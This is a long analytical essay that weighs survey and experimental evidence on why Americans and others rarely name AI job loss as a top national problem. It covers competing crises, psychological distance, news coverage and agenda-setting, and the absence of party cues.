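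Other pandemic studies disagree about the size and direction of the effect on worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway and a rise across several European countries. They also cite survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. Reminding people of one crisis can therefore weaken support for action on another problem, at least for the length of a survey. But these results fall well short of showing that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among crises.

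### War in Ukraine

Ukrainians' answers to Gallup's survey were almost all about security. A separate survey shows that people who give that answer can still worry about other problems. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analyzed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainian adults, conducted in September and October 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale invasion. Of those interviewed, 48.9% were rather or very worried about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change within three years.

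The people whom the war hit hardest were the most likely to be highly worried about climate-related weather, the opposite of what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry. Among those who said the war had changed their life completely, 56% were highly worried, compared with 40% of those who reported a significant but smaller impact and 44% of those who reported a relatively low one. After adjusting for age, gender and where people lived, the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the hardest-hit group as in the least affected group.

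The survey does not prove that war makes people worry about the climate. It has no prewar baseline, and anxious people may give high answers to every such question. The weather question also covered only three years, so it measured a fairly near threat. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites other evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts. Still, the Ukrainian answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a limited amount of worry, which a war could use up. Nearly half of a population under attack was seriously worried about the weather, yet such worries were almost absent from the country's answers to Gallup two years later.

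### Do warnings of extinction distract from job losses?

The same dispute exists within the debate about AI, where some critics argue that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

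Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to groups that read five news headlines with short introductions, either all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks, or all about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

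The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though with a finite pool of concern they should have fallen. The increase in the third experiment was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

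In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the correction. The third experiment showed no such drop. It included only Americans, so it could not rule out an effect among the British participants, but one borderline result among so many tests is weak evidence.

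Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and job losses were among the risks that concerned them most. It is therefore implausible that AI job loss ranks low in priority polls because people fear human extinction.

The experiments provide less evidence about prices and war. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether a distant threat distracts from nearer ones, while the argument about AI's low rank is that present hardship distracts from future harm. Both threats in their experiments also came from AI, so thinking about one could easily have brought the other to mind. A closer test would show people headlines about rent or fuel prices, then measure their worry about AI and jobs, and measure it again a few weeks later, since reading five headlines is very different from living through a year of high prices.

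Ratings by individuals also don't show how governments divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that the Zurich researchers' result leaves open whether existential risk takes up funding and regulators' attention. A legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose a subject, even if its voters are worried about all of them.

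### What competition can explain about AI

This evidence gives fairly good support to the idea that urgent problems take attention away from slower ones, but little support to the idea that they reduce worry about them. Issues also compete for first place whenever a survey question allows only one answer. AI therefore plausibly ranks low because prices, health costs and war take up the time people spend thinking and talking about politics, while their worry about AI stays the same. This would explain how a large majority can expect AI to cut jobs while hardly anyone names it as the main problem.

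In AI's case, however, urgent problems have at most kept it from rising among the public's priorities, so "push aside" is slightly misleading. Climate change had a substantial share of public attention before the pandemic and lost some of it, but AI has had almost none to lose, since its share in Gallup's monthly American poll has always been tiny. Mentions of technology even rose slightly in August 2026, when mentions of economic problems jumped.

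Urgent problems also compete with every slow-moving issue, so that competition can't explain why some of them rank higher than others. The federal debt competes with grocery bills and the war just as AI does, yet far more of Navigator's respondents put the debt first than put AI first.

A calm year would test the attention account. If it is right, more people would name AI once prices settled and the war ended, unless another issue took their attention first. Gallup's results from richer countries suggest that many might complain about the government instead.

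## The view that the threat feels distant and seems to fall on others

Prices and wars draw attention from every slow-moving issue, so AI's low rank may also depend on how people picture AI job loss. Someone can believe that AI will destroy millions of jobs and still imagine this happening years from now, in another industry, to people they don't know. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far off something feels in time, place, likelihood or the kind of people it affects. People might worry about a harm that feels distant when a pollster brings it up, yet not think of it when asked to name the country's main problem.

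Surveys suggest that many people, though far from all, see AI job loss as distant. There is much less evidence that this is why they give it low priority.

### Construal level theory

This view usually rests on construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). A construal is a person's mental picture of something, and its level is how abstract that picture is. Under the theory, people picture something more abstractly the further it is from their direct experience, with distance measured from themselves, here and now. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the celebration of a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there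 from the hotel.

The theory has four kinds of distance, and all of them can apply to losing a job to AI.

| Kind of distance | What it concerns | A distant version | A close version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When it happens | AI replaces most accountants in the 2040s | The firm switches to AI bookkeeping next month |
| Space | Where it happens | A software company on another continent cuts staff | The call center across the street closes |
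| Social | Who it happens to | Translators the person has never met | The colleague at the next desk |
| Likelihood | Whether it happens at all | One scenario in a think tank's report | Cuts that a manager has already announced |

Trope and Liberman also argued that the four kinds of distance are linked in people's minds and have similar effects on what people predict, prefer and do. If so, a worker who reads about layoffs on another continent may also feel that the change is years off. The worker would think of something like "disruption in the labor market" rather than picture telling their family that the job is gone. The abstract version is less frightening and harder to turn into a demand that a politician could meet.

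However, a large replication found little sign that distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues ran four experiments, one for each kind of distance, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. In the time experiment, people imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, then chose a concrete or an abstract description of each activity. Making a list, for instance, could be described as "writing things down" or "getting organized". People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the original 1998 experiment found an effect more than ten times as large.

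The experiments on place and likelihood found no clear effect. In the likelihood experiment, people imagined helping a friend move for a job that the friend had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting. They described the tasks in almost the same way in both cases. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more flattering.

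Defenders of the theory dispute these results. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, argues that many participants were inattentive, that some were not tested in their native language, and that the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. It also reports a new study that did find the effect of time. The objection about inattention seems fairly weak, since Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check and got very similar estimates. But choosing between two descriptions captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction, so a better measure could still find a larger effect.

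People may just care less about a harm that is ten years off or has a 5% chance of happening, however they picture it. This simpler version of the distance account doesn't need the theory, and Wlezien's I × P formula already allows for it. It only requires people to see AI job loss as far away or unlikely, which surveys can check.

### When people expect it to happen

For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to "a very large increase in unemployment" and asked those who said yes to choose a time period. About 9% expected the increase within five years, 19% in six to ten years, and 13% later. The other 59% thought it would never happen.

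Relatively few Swedes, then, expected mass unemployment but thought it was far off. About two thirds of those who expected it thought it would come within ten years, and only about one in twenty thought it was more than twenty years away. The survey could record longer timelines, since nearly a third of those who expected superintelligent machines beyond human control put them more than twenty years away.

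In Sweden, most of these respondents thought AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment. That explains why they didn't name it as a top problem, without any theory about how they pictured the threat. Calling the threat "distant" is therefore slightly misleading, because the word suggests that people accept the threat but don't feel it.

The Swedish survey is a limited guide to opinion elsewhere. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and it is now two years old. The question also used the words "very large", so anyone who expected moderate job losses had to answer no. This may partly explain why the Swedes seem so much calmer than Americans, most of whom expect AI to cut jobs over the next decade. Ten years spans more than one election, so the 9% of Swedes who expected mass unemployment within five years have the clearest reason to raise it at the next one.

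### Worried for society, less worried for oneself

The personal-societal gap is the tendency to expect a harm for society more than for oneself. Travis M. measured it for the website Clearer Thinking in *What's scaring people about AI?*, with 403 American participants in October 2025. Asked about AI's effects on their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern and 36% chose one of the two lowest. Asked about its effects on society, 55% chose one of the two highest levels and 21% one of the two lowest. Overall, 43% of participants were more concerned for society than for themselves, while the reverse was true of only 2.4%.

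More than half the participants gave the same answer to both questions, and the average gap between the two answers was modest, at about half a point on the response scale. The questions covered all of AI's effects, and job losses ranked fourth among participants' sixteen concerns, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Authoritarian control affects a whole country, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with work.

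People can show a personal-societal gap while judging their own risk correctly. Suppose everyone at a company of 100 people correctly expects AI to eliminate 20 jobs, but nobody knows which ones. Each worker can be certain that colleagues will lose their jobs and also be right to think that they will probably keep their own.

People might also show a gap for at least three other reasons. They may be too optimistic about themselves, for instance by overrating how well they would adapt. They may know more about their own work than about anyone else's. A nurse knows how much of a shift goes into calming frightened patients, but may know an accountant's job only by its title. Finally, people see their own workplace directly but learn about the rest of the economy largely from the news, which covers a mass layoff more than an office where nothing has changed.

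The Clearer Thinking study didn't test these explanations, but they predict different patterns. If optimism were the main cause, the gap should appear almost everywhere. If people's knowledge of their own tasks mattered more, the gap should depend on their jobs, and it could shrink or reverse among those who have watched AI do their work. The influence of the news is harder to test without knowing what each person reads.

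### Differences between countries and occupations

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves. Danish and especially Indian workers thought the opposite. This pattern is hard to explain by a universal tendency to be more optimistic about oneself than about society.

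Of the four countries, Denmark had the people least worried about being replaced themselves. The gap reversed there because Danes were even less worried about the wider effects. In India, 27% of respondents named AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next ten years. But the Indian respondents were all online, and 77% were university graduates, so they don't represent the country's workforce.

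Jacobs's personal and societal measures also cover different topics. The personal score includes what people expect to happen to jobs in their industry, and the societal score includes AI's effect on national politics. A British worker who thinks AI will ruin politics but not affect employment would still appear to have a personal-societal gap. The results show that the gap varies between countries, but not exactly how large it is for job loss alone.

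Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This roughly matches researchers' expectations about which jobs have the most tasks AI will be able to do. People therefore seem to draw on what they know about their own work, and this knowledge does not always reassure them. In India, people who actively used AI at work saw more risk to their own job than others did, but less risk to society.

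Even so, 57% of white-collar workers considered replacement unlikely, as did 69% of manual and service workers. In the workforce as a whole, 37% thought AI could well replace them, so a large minority did see the threat as applying to themselves.

### What changes when the question becomes personal

Surveys in Latin America show how much these answers can depend on whose job the question is about. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed 48,403 responses from 16 countries in Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey. The question changed from one survey to the next. The researchers sorted people into four groups by background and political attitudes, and the ranges below run from the least worried group to the most worried.

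| Year | What people had to agree or disagree with | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will eliminate more jobs than they create | 74–79% |
| 2018 | Robots will take my job or a family member's | About 84% |
| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within ten years | 42–48% |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job in ten years' time | 45–49% |

About three quarters of people agreed when the question was about jobs in general, and fewer than half agreed when it was about their own. The questions were asked in different years, so some of the difference could reflect a real change in opinion rather than the change in wording. The 2020 and 2023 questions also set a ten-year limit, which the 2018 question apparently lacked.

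In 2018, more people expected robots to affect their own family than had expected a net loss of jobs the year before. This is partly because a family has several members who could lose a job. If four members each have an independent 30% chance of losing their job, the chance that at least one of them will is 76%. A person can therefore feel fairly safe and still expect automation to affect someone they love.

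I would not put too much weight on that one year, however.

Nobody strongly disagreed in 2018, but more than 12% did in 2020 and 2023, which suggests that the answer options or their coding also changed.

In the Latin American series, people with less education were the most afraid of losing their jobs, whereas Jacobs found more fear among white-collar workers. The Latin American questions, last asked in 2023, were mostly about robots, and people may well think of factory jobs when asked about robots and office jobs when asked about AI.

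### Workers who think it could be them

The most serious objection to a simple "not me" account comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Because the question was about respondents' own jobs in the near future, the answers are unlikely to reflect worries about other people's jobs or a distant threat.

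Roughly half of American workers see little risk to themselves, while much of the other half sees a substantial risk, a deep split that the average doesn't show. Among workers who didn't use AI, 53% put their risk below 5%. Since non-users averaged 18% overall, the remaining 47% must have averaged between 33% and 38%. Among AI users, 40% put their risk below 5%, and the rest must have averaged about 40%.

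People more familiar with AI were more afraid, as in Jacobs's Indian sample. Each additional ten hours of AI use per week was associated with a 3.2-point increase in the perceived chance of job loss, even among people in the same broad occupation and with similar backgrounds. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming or designing technology, and those with less fear were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become afraid when they watch AI do a central part of their job. Frightened workers might also use AI more to keep up, which would produce the same correlation.

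The 20% figure probably overstates what people really expect. Hartley and colleagues cite a New York Fed survey in which workers gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year, and elsewhere they put such estimates at 16% to 18%. Those rates imply a two-year risk of 24% to 33%, so a 20% risk from AI alone would make up well over half of all the job loss that people expect. Some respondents may have given a high number because the question had just drawn their attention to AI, or picked a round figure because they had no idea. But even if the true average were half as large, many workers would still believe they faced a real risk.

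### Does distance lower the rank, or just accompany it?

Climate change is a useful comparison, because campaigners and researchers have long treated distance as a major reason the public doesn't act on it. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) describes how familiar images of the crisis, which show faraway animals most people have never encountered, can make it seem abstract. Making the problem feel closer would plausibly lead people to act.

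Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little support for the idea that people fail to act on climate change because it feels distant. Opinion polls showed most people already saw climate change as happening now and nearby. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it feel closer did not reliably lead to more action. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, adds that many findings that support this idea are only correlations.

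The review is about climate action, not how people rank problems, so it can't settle whether distance explains AI's low rank, but it does cast doubt on that explanation. If most people see climate change as close, distance can't be the main reason so few Americans name it as the top problem. Health care is even closer, and few people name that either. An issue can evidently feel near and still rank low, so making AI job loss feel closer might not raise its rank by much.

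Another weakness of the personal-societal gap as an explanation is that Gallup asks about the most important problem facing "this country", not the one facing the respondent. People who feel safe at work but fear for society should therefore be more likely to name AI in that poll than in one about their own lives. The gap would lower AI's rank only among people who judge the country's problems by their own circumstances, as some probably do.

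Paying little attention to AI could also make the threat seem distant, rather than the reverse. Someone who rarely thinks about AI has no detailed picture of how they might lose their job to it, so "in ten years or so" is an easy answer to give a pollster. Or another belief could explain both. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype, for example, would call job losses unlikely and worry about something else.

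The American numbers fit one version of the distance account, in which people put AI first only when they think they will probably lose their own job soon. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, a little over a third of workers used AI at work, and 10% of those users thought they had a more than 50% chance of losing their job to it. That is nearly 4% of workers, or about 2% of all adults, because roughly six in ten adults have a job. In September 2026, about 2% of Americans named either technology or unemployment as the top problem.

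The match may be a coincidence, and it leaves out frightened workers who don't use AI. To find out whether these are the same people, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents how likely they are to lose their job to AI and what the country's main problem is. Even then, people who fear for their jobs may differ from others in many ways, so experiments that vary how soon respondents are told the job losses will come would be a better test of whether distance itself matters.

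## The view that news coverage and political parties set the ranking

Few people have seen AI replace a colleague, so most of what the public knows about the threat to jobs comes from the news, politicians, or friends and coworkers who got it from those sources. If journalists rarely present AI job loss as a national problem, and the parties don't fight over it, it may not come to mind when a pollster asks people to name the country's main problem.

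### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from their opinions on those issues. A newspaper that runs a crime story on its front page every day may well convince readers that crime matters, even if it doesn't persuade them to favor longer prison sentences.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential election. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided on a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also collected stories from the five newspapers, two magazines and two evening news broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. They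 then sorted the answers and the stories into the same categories and compared them.

The voters' priorities matched the news almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be an exact match. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were just following news about the party they leaned toward. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about that party.

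These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The published breakdown names only five issues, and two lists that short can agree closely by chance. Journalists and voters may also have been reacting to the same events, such as the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw conceded that a correlation doesn't prove influence, but argued that voters had almost no way to follow the campaign except through the news. That is a good argument about the campaign, but it is weaker for the war, because many families had a son serving and could learn about it from him.

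Most later comparisons of news coverage with the public's priorities have found correlations of at least 0.50, according to an overview by McCombs. One found a correlation of 0.78 between news magazines' coverage during the 1960s and answers to Gallup's most important problem question.

### Experiments with altered news broadcasts

To find out whether news coverage changes people's priorities, researchers have to control what people watch. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) did this with residents of New Haven, Connecticut, in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. Participants filled in a questionnaire, then came to an office at Yale University on each of the next four days to watch what they believed was the previous evening's news. The researchers had secretly inserted old stories about a particular problem into the newscasts. Participants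 filled in a second questionnaire a day after the last broadcast.

Both questionnaires asked about eight national problems. Participants rated each problem's importance, the need for government action on it, how much they cared about it and how much they talked about it. The researchers added the four ratings to get a score from 4 to 20.

| Date | Subject of the added stories | Viewers | Added coverage | Rank of the problem |
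|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Weaknesses in US defense | 13 | 4 stories, 18 minutes | From sixth to second |
| February 1981 | Weaknesses in US defense | 15 | 5 stories, 17 minutes | From sixth to fourth |
| February 1981 | Pollution | 14 | 5 stories, 15 minutes | From fifth to second |
| February 1981 | Inflation | 15 | 8 stories, 21 minutes | No effect on its importance score |

Inflation began with an average score of 18.5, so it had almost no room to rise. In the first experiment, a control group of 15 people saw no defense stories, and defense kept its place in their ranking. Because the researchers randomly assigned viewing sessions to the different newscasts, the added stories are the most likely cause of the changes.

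The groups were tiny, and one day is a short time for an effect to last. Participants also rated each problem separately, so they could rate defense as more important without ranking it above problems such as paying rent. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder later combined a longer series of such experiments with opinion surveys and also concluded that extended coverage makes an issue more important to viewers.

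The added defense stories were all about something going wrong, so the experiments tested only news about problems. A cheerful story about a new fighter jet might have had no such effect. Much AI news is closer to that kind of cheerful story about new technology.

News coverage should affect how the public ranks AI more than how it ranks prices, because people see prices for themselves when they shop. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of studies and described the evidence that coverage influences which issues people consider important as mixed but mostly supportive, especially for issues that don't directly affect most people's lives. AI job loss still doesn't directly affect most workers. However, a few outlets can no longer supply a whole town's political news, and Bennett and Iyengar (2008) questioned whether older findings about media influence would hold after such changes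 in the audience.

### How much AI news is about jobs

The amount of coverage an issue gets is different from its framing, meaning which aspects the coverage emphasizes. A newspaper can run three front-page stories about AI, on a chipmaker's shares, a new chatbot and a copyright lawsuit, without mentioning jobs.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report from the media-monitoring firm CARMA, is one of the largest recent counts of AI coverage. It covers 6,006 articles that leading outlets in 45 markets published between January and June 2026. Job losses made up 13% of the objections to AI, second to ethical concerns at 32%. But opportunities outnumbered risks by about two to one. If objections took up a third of the coverage, job losses would account for only about 4% of it. That estimate is crude, and the true figure could be higher, since 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI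 concerned layoffs.

Chief executives and other senior executives also made up 55% of the commentators in these articles, while unions made up 1%. Many executives spoke of retraining and of AI helping workers rather than replacing them. Reporters evidently didn't just repeat this, because 52% of the articles linking chief executives to layoffs were negative in tone. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets in 2018, had already found that most articles about AI started from industry concerns.

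Work had a larger share of coverage in a Danish study. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and assigned each to one main category. Company strategy came first with 33%, followed by technology with 19%. But in the national news media, 21% of articles were mainly about working life and employees, almost as many as were about strategy. The sample left out AI stories with no link to a company, so work probably had a smaller share of Danish AI news overall. "Working life" is also a much broader category than job loss.

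Jobs don't seem to have dominated American coverage of AI up to 2024 either. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles from six countries and found that about 40% reported some harm from AI. Of the American articles that did, 37% covered socioeconomic or environmental harms, a category that includes inequality and pollution as well as jobs. If American outlets reported harms as often as the whole sample did, about 15% of their AI articles covered this category.

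Careful journalism may keep future job losses out of the news. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading US newspapers, found that their AI coverage emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. That is a sensible way to report on a hyped technology, but most of the job losses people fear have not happened yet.

AI stories may also be less alarming than other news. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to rate the tone of articles from 2022 to 2024. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for other articles. The other articles all contained the term "AI" somewhere, so they weren't a random sample of the news. Still, readers judging which problem was the country's biggest would probably have seen gloomier coverage of other issues.

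Some critics think the press has covered AI layoffs too eagerly. Truthdig's *About That 'AI Job Apocalypse'* points out that 1.5 to 2 million Americans are laid off or fired in a typical month, so reporters can always find anecdotes to fit a story about AI. This is consistent with the counts above, because journalists can exaggerate a danger even if their stories about it are a small part of the news.

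### Why years of AI coverage haven't moved the polls

AI has been in the news constantly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, yet the share of Gallup's respondents who name technology has stayed at or below about 1%. This is an obvious problem for the view that coverage sets the ranking.

One possible explanation is Zhu's model of competing issues, in which an issue's share of public attention settles at its share of the news. Suppose AI takes up 5% of the news and a tenth of those stories are about jobs. Stories about AI and jobs are then 0.5% of the news, so about 0.5% of people should name the issue, which is close to what Gallup finds. This would reconcile the theory with the polling, but perhaps too easily, since nearly any low number would fit if researchers could decide afterward which stories count.

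The change in the tone of coverage is a slightly better test. The share of AI articles in CARMA's data that were negative rose from 13% in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Americans naming technology in Gallup's poll hardly moved. So more negative coverage worldwide was not enough to move AI up the American ranking, at least within a few months. News about jobs could still have an effect, because much of the new criticism was about warfare, cybercrime and misinformation.

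People's feelings about AI didn't follow the coverage either. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports that public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% in CARMA's surveys over the same period, while signals of trust in media coverage fell from 35% to 26%. Sanchis suggests that people increasingly judge AI by their own use of it. The results suggest that readers don't simply absorb the tone of what they read. This doesn't refute agenda-setting theory, which concerns what people think about, not whether they trust it.

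Answers to open-ended questions can change quickly when something dramatic happens. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), the share of American voters who named ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, as the most important political issue rose from 5% to 13% in one week in January. It was down to 6% by mid-February. In early March, after the Iran war began, it was 2%, and 29% of voters named Iran or foreign policy (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Nothing similar has happened with AI. These polls can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events, since a war would alarm people however editors covered it.

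AI job loss rarely gives editors an event to cover. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites research describing a "big freeze" in hiring rather than mass layoffs. It is hard for the evening news to cover jobs that employers never advertise. I find this explanation more convincing than the idea that AI needs more coverage.

### The issue-attention cycle

In a 1972 essay about environmental concern, the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle." At first the problem alarms some experts but gets little public attention. Then a dramatic event suddenly alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Their interest fades in the fourth stage, often as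 another issue arrives. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programs set up to deal with it may survive.

The ICE figures look like a very fast version of the rise and fall that Downs described, though a few weeks of polling can't show whether people had thought about costs. AI job loss doesn't fit the full cycle, because it has never peaked in open-ended polls. The first stage is the closest match, but an imperfect one, because Downs described a public that had barely noticed the problem, and most Americans already tell pollsters that they expect AI to cut jobs.

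AI may also be too broad a subject to have a single cycle. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports of harm from AI into 14 groups and found that some were getting a growing share of coverage, some were getting a shrinking share, and others came and went. Interest in fake videos could peak and fade before interest in job losses had begun to rise.

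Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it soon stopped being exciting to watch. So far, AI job loss seems to have the first two features and probably the third. If he was right, a wave of layoffs could take AI to the top of the polls and people could still lose interest before anyone had solved the problem. But the theory doesn't predict when the first stage will end, so we can't use it to judge whether AI's low rank is about to change.

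### Missing party cues

Political parties influence the news as well as their own supporters. McCombs and Shaw noted that the media's emphasis in 1968 largely reflected the candidates' own. Some of the apparent influence of journalists may therefore come from politicians.

A party cue is a signal from a political party to its supporters about how much an issue matters and which side to take. In the clearest case, leaders raise an issue in speeches and blame the other party for it. Reporters cover the argument, and supporters learn that the issue is important and what people like them think about it. A voter who fears AI but never hears such an argument doesn't connect that fear with a political side. When a pollster asks about the country's main problem, a subject the parties are already fighting over may come to mind first.

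Americans seem unusually likely to agree with neither party on AI. In the July 2026 Pew survey, Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on twelve policy areas. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% chose the Republicans, and 51% agreed with neither. On the other eleven, the share choosing neither ranged from 21% on immigration to 33% on the budget deficit.

Some people who answered "neither" may not have known where the parties stood, while others may have known and disliked both positions, so the answer is an imperfect measure of missing cues. A comparison with Puck's July poll of likely voters raises a larger problem.

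| Issue | Agree with neither party (Daniller and colleagues) | Call it the country's biggest issue (Puck) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 51% | 2% |
| Economy | 25% | 9% (jobs and the economy) |
| Education | 25% | 1% |
| Abortion | 24% | 1% |
| Environment and climate | 24% | 2% |
| Immigration | 21% | 10% |

Most Americans can say which party they agree with on abortion and climate change, but hardly any call either one the biggest issue. So clear party positions are not enough to raise an issue in the national ranking. They may have more effect within one party, since Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to name the environment as a priority.

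Early in 2026, both parties' voters were similarly afraid of AI's effect on jobs. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), Kamala Harris voters were 53 points more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the number of American jobs than a positive one, and Trump voters were 45 points more likely. With so little disagreement, neither party had an obvious opponent to attack on the issue.

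Elected politicians were also hard to tell apart on AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* reports that Congress almost unanimously rejected a plan to stop states from regulating AI, but that President Trump then issued an order challenging state regulation. The article argues that this disrupted the parties' positions and could make AI a partisan issue.

There are some early signs of partisan division over AI. *In AI We Trust* (2025), a survey of American adults, found that the link between support for AI and trust in the people and organizations managing it differed between liberals and conservatives. News outlets on each side also warn of different dangers. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, 26% of articles about AI harms in right-wing outlets covered socioeconomic or environmental risks, compared with 37% in left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets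 wrote more about misuse and discrimination, including claims that AI systems favored the left. If the parties take up AI, their supporters may hear more about censorship or bias than about jobs.

### Do parties lead voters or follow them?

The parties may say little about job loss from AI because voters don't rank the issue highly, rather than the other way round. Campaigns poll voters often, and a candidate who learns that they care most about prices will talk about prices.

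Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff in April 2026 which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI and data centers (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), while 93% chose rising prices. The published slide gives no sample size, so the small gap between the parties may be due to chance.

The staff seem to have judged voters' priorities roughly correctly, since likely voters in Puck's poll that month also put the cost of living far ahead of AI. These staff help decide what members of Congress talk about, so this fits the idea that parties follow voters' priorities.

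Even an accurate reading of the polls could keep AI low in the ranking. If staff see that voters don't mention AI, they advise members to talk about something else, and voters then hear little that would make them mention it. Neither the Pew figures nor the staff poll can show how strong this feedback loop is. To find out, a researcher would need to interview the same voters before and after a party leader made AI job loss a central theme, and check whether that party's supporters gave the issue higher priority before other voters did.

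### Blue Rose Research and the rise of AI

One pollster has found that AI is becoming more important to voters. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had risen more in the past year than any other. The firm's March 2026 report on data centers ranked it 30th of 40. By then AI had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

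Blue Rose used a different method from Gallup and Puck, which may explain why it found a change and they did not. It ran a maxdiff experiment on which issue facing America was the most important. In the usual form, each person sees a few issues at a time and picks the most and least important from each set, and researchers combine the choices into a ranking of the whole list. A climb from 36th to 29th shows up clearly in such a ranking, while a poll that records only first choices might put the issue at 1% both times. AI can therefore be gaining ground among the issues people care about less without yet competing with the cost of living.

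The rise is easy to overstate, because an issue near the bottom of a list has more room to climb than one near the top, and 28 issues still ranked above AI. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, also calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document, because its last slide identifies which AI messages increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to treat the policy questions with care, since their wording can favor one answer. It is a weaker objection to the ranking, since a firm trying to exaggerate voters' interest in AI would be unlikely to rank it 29th.

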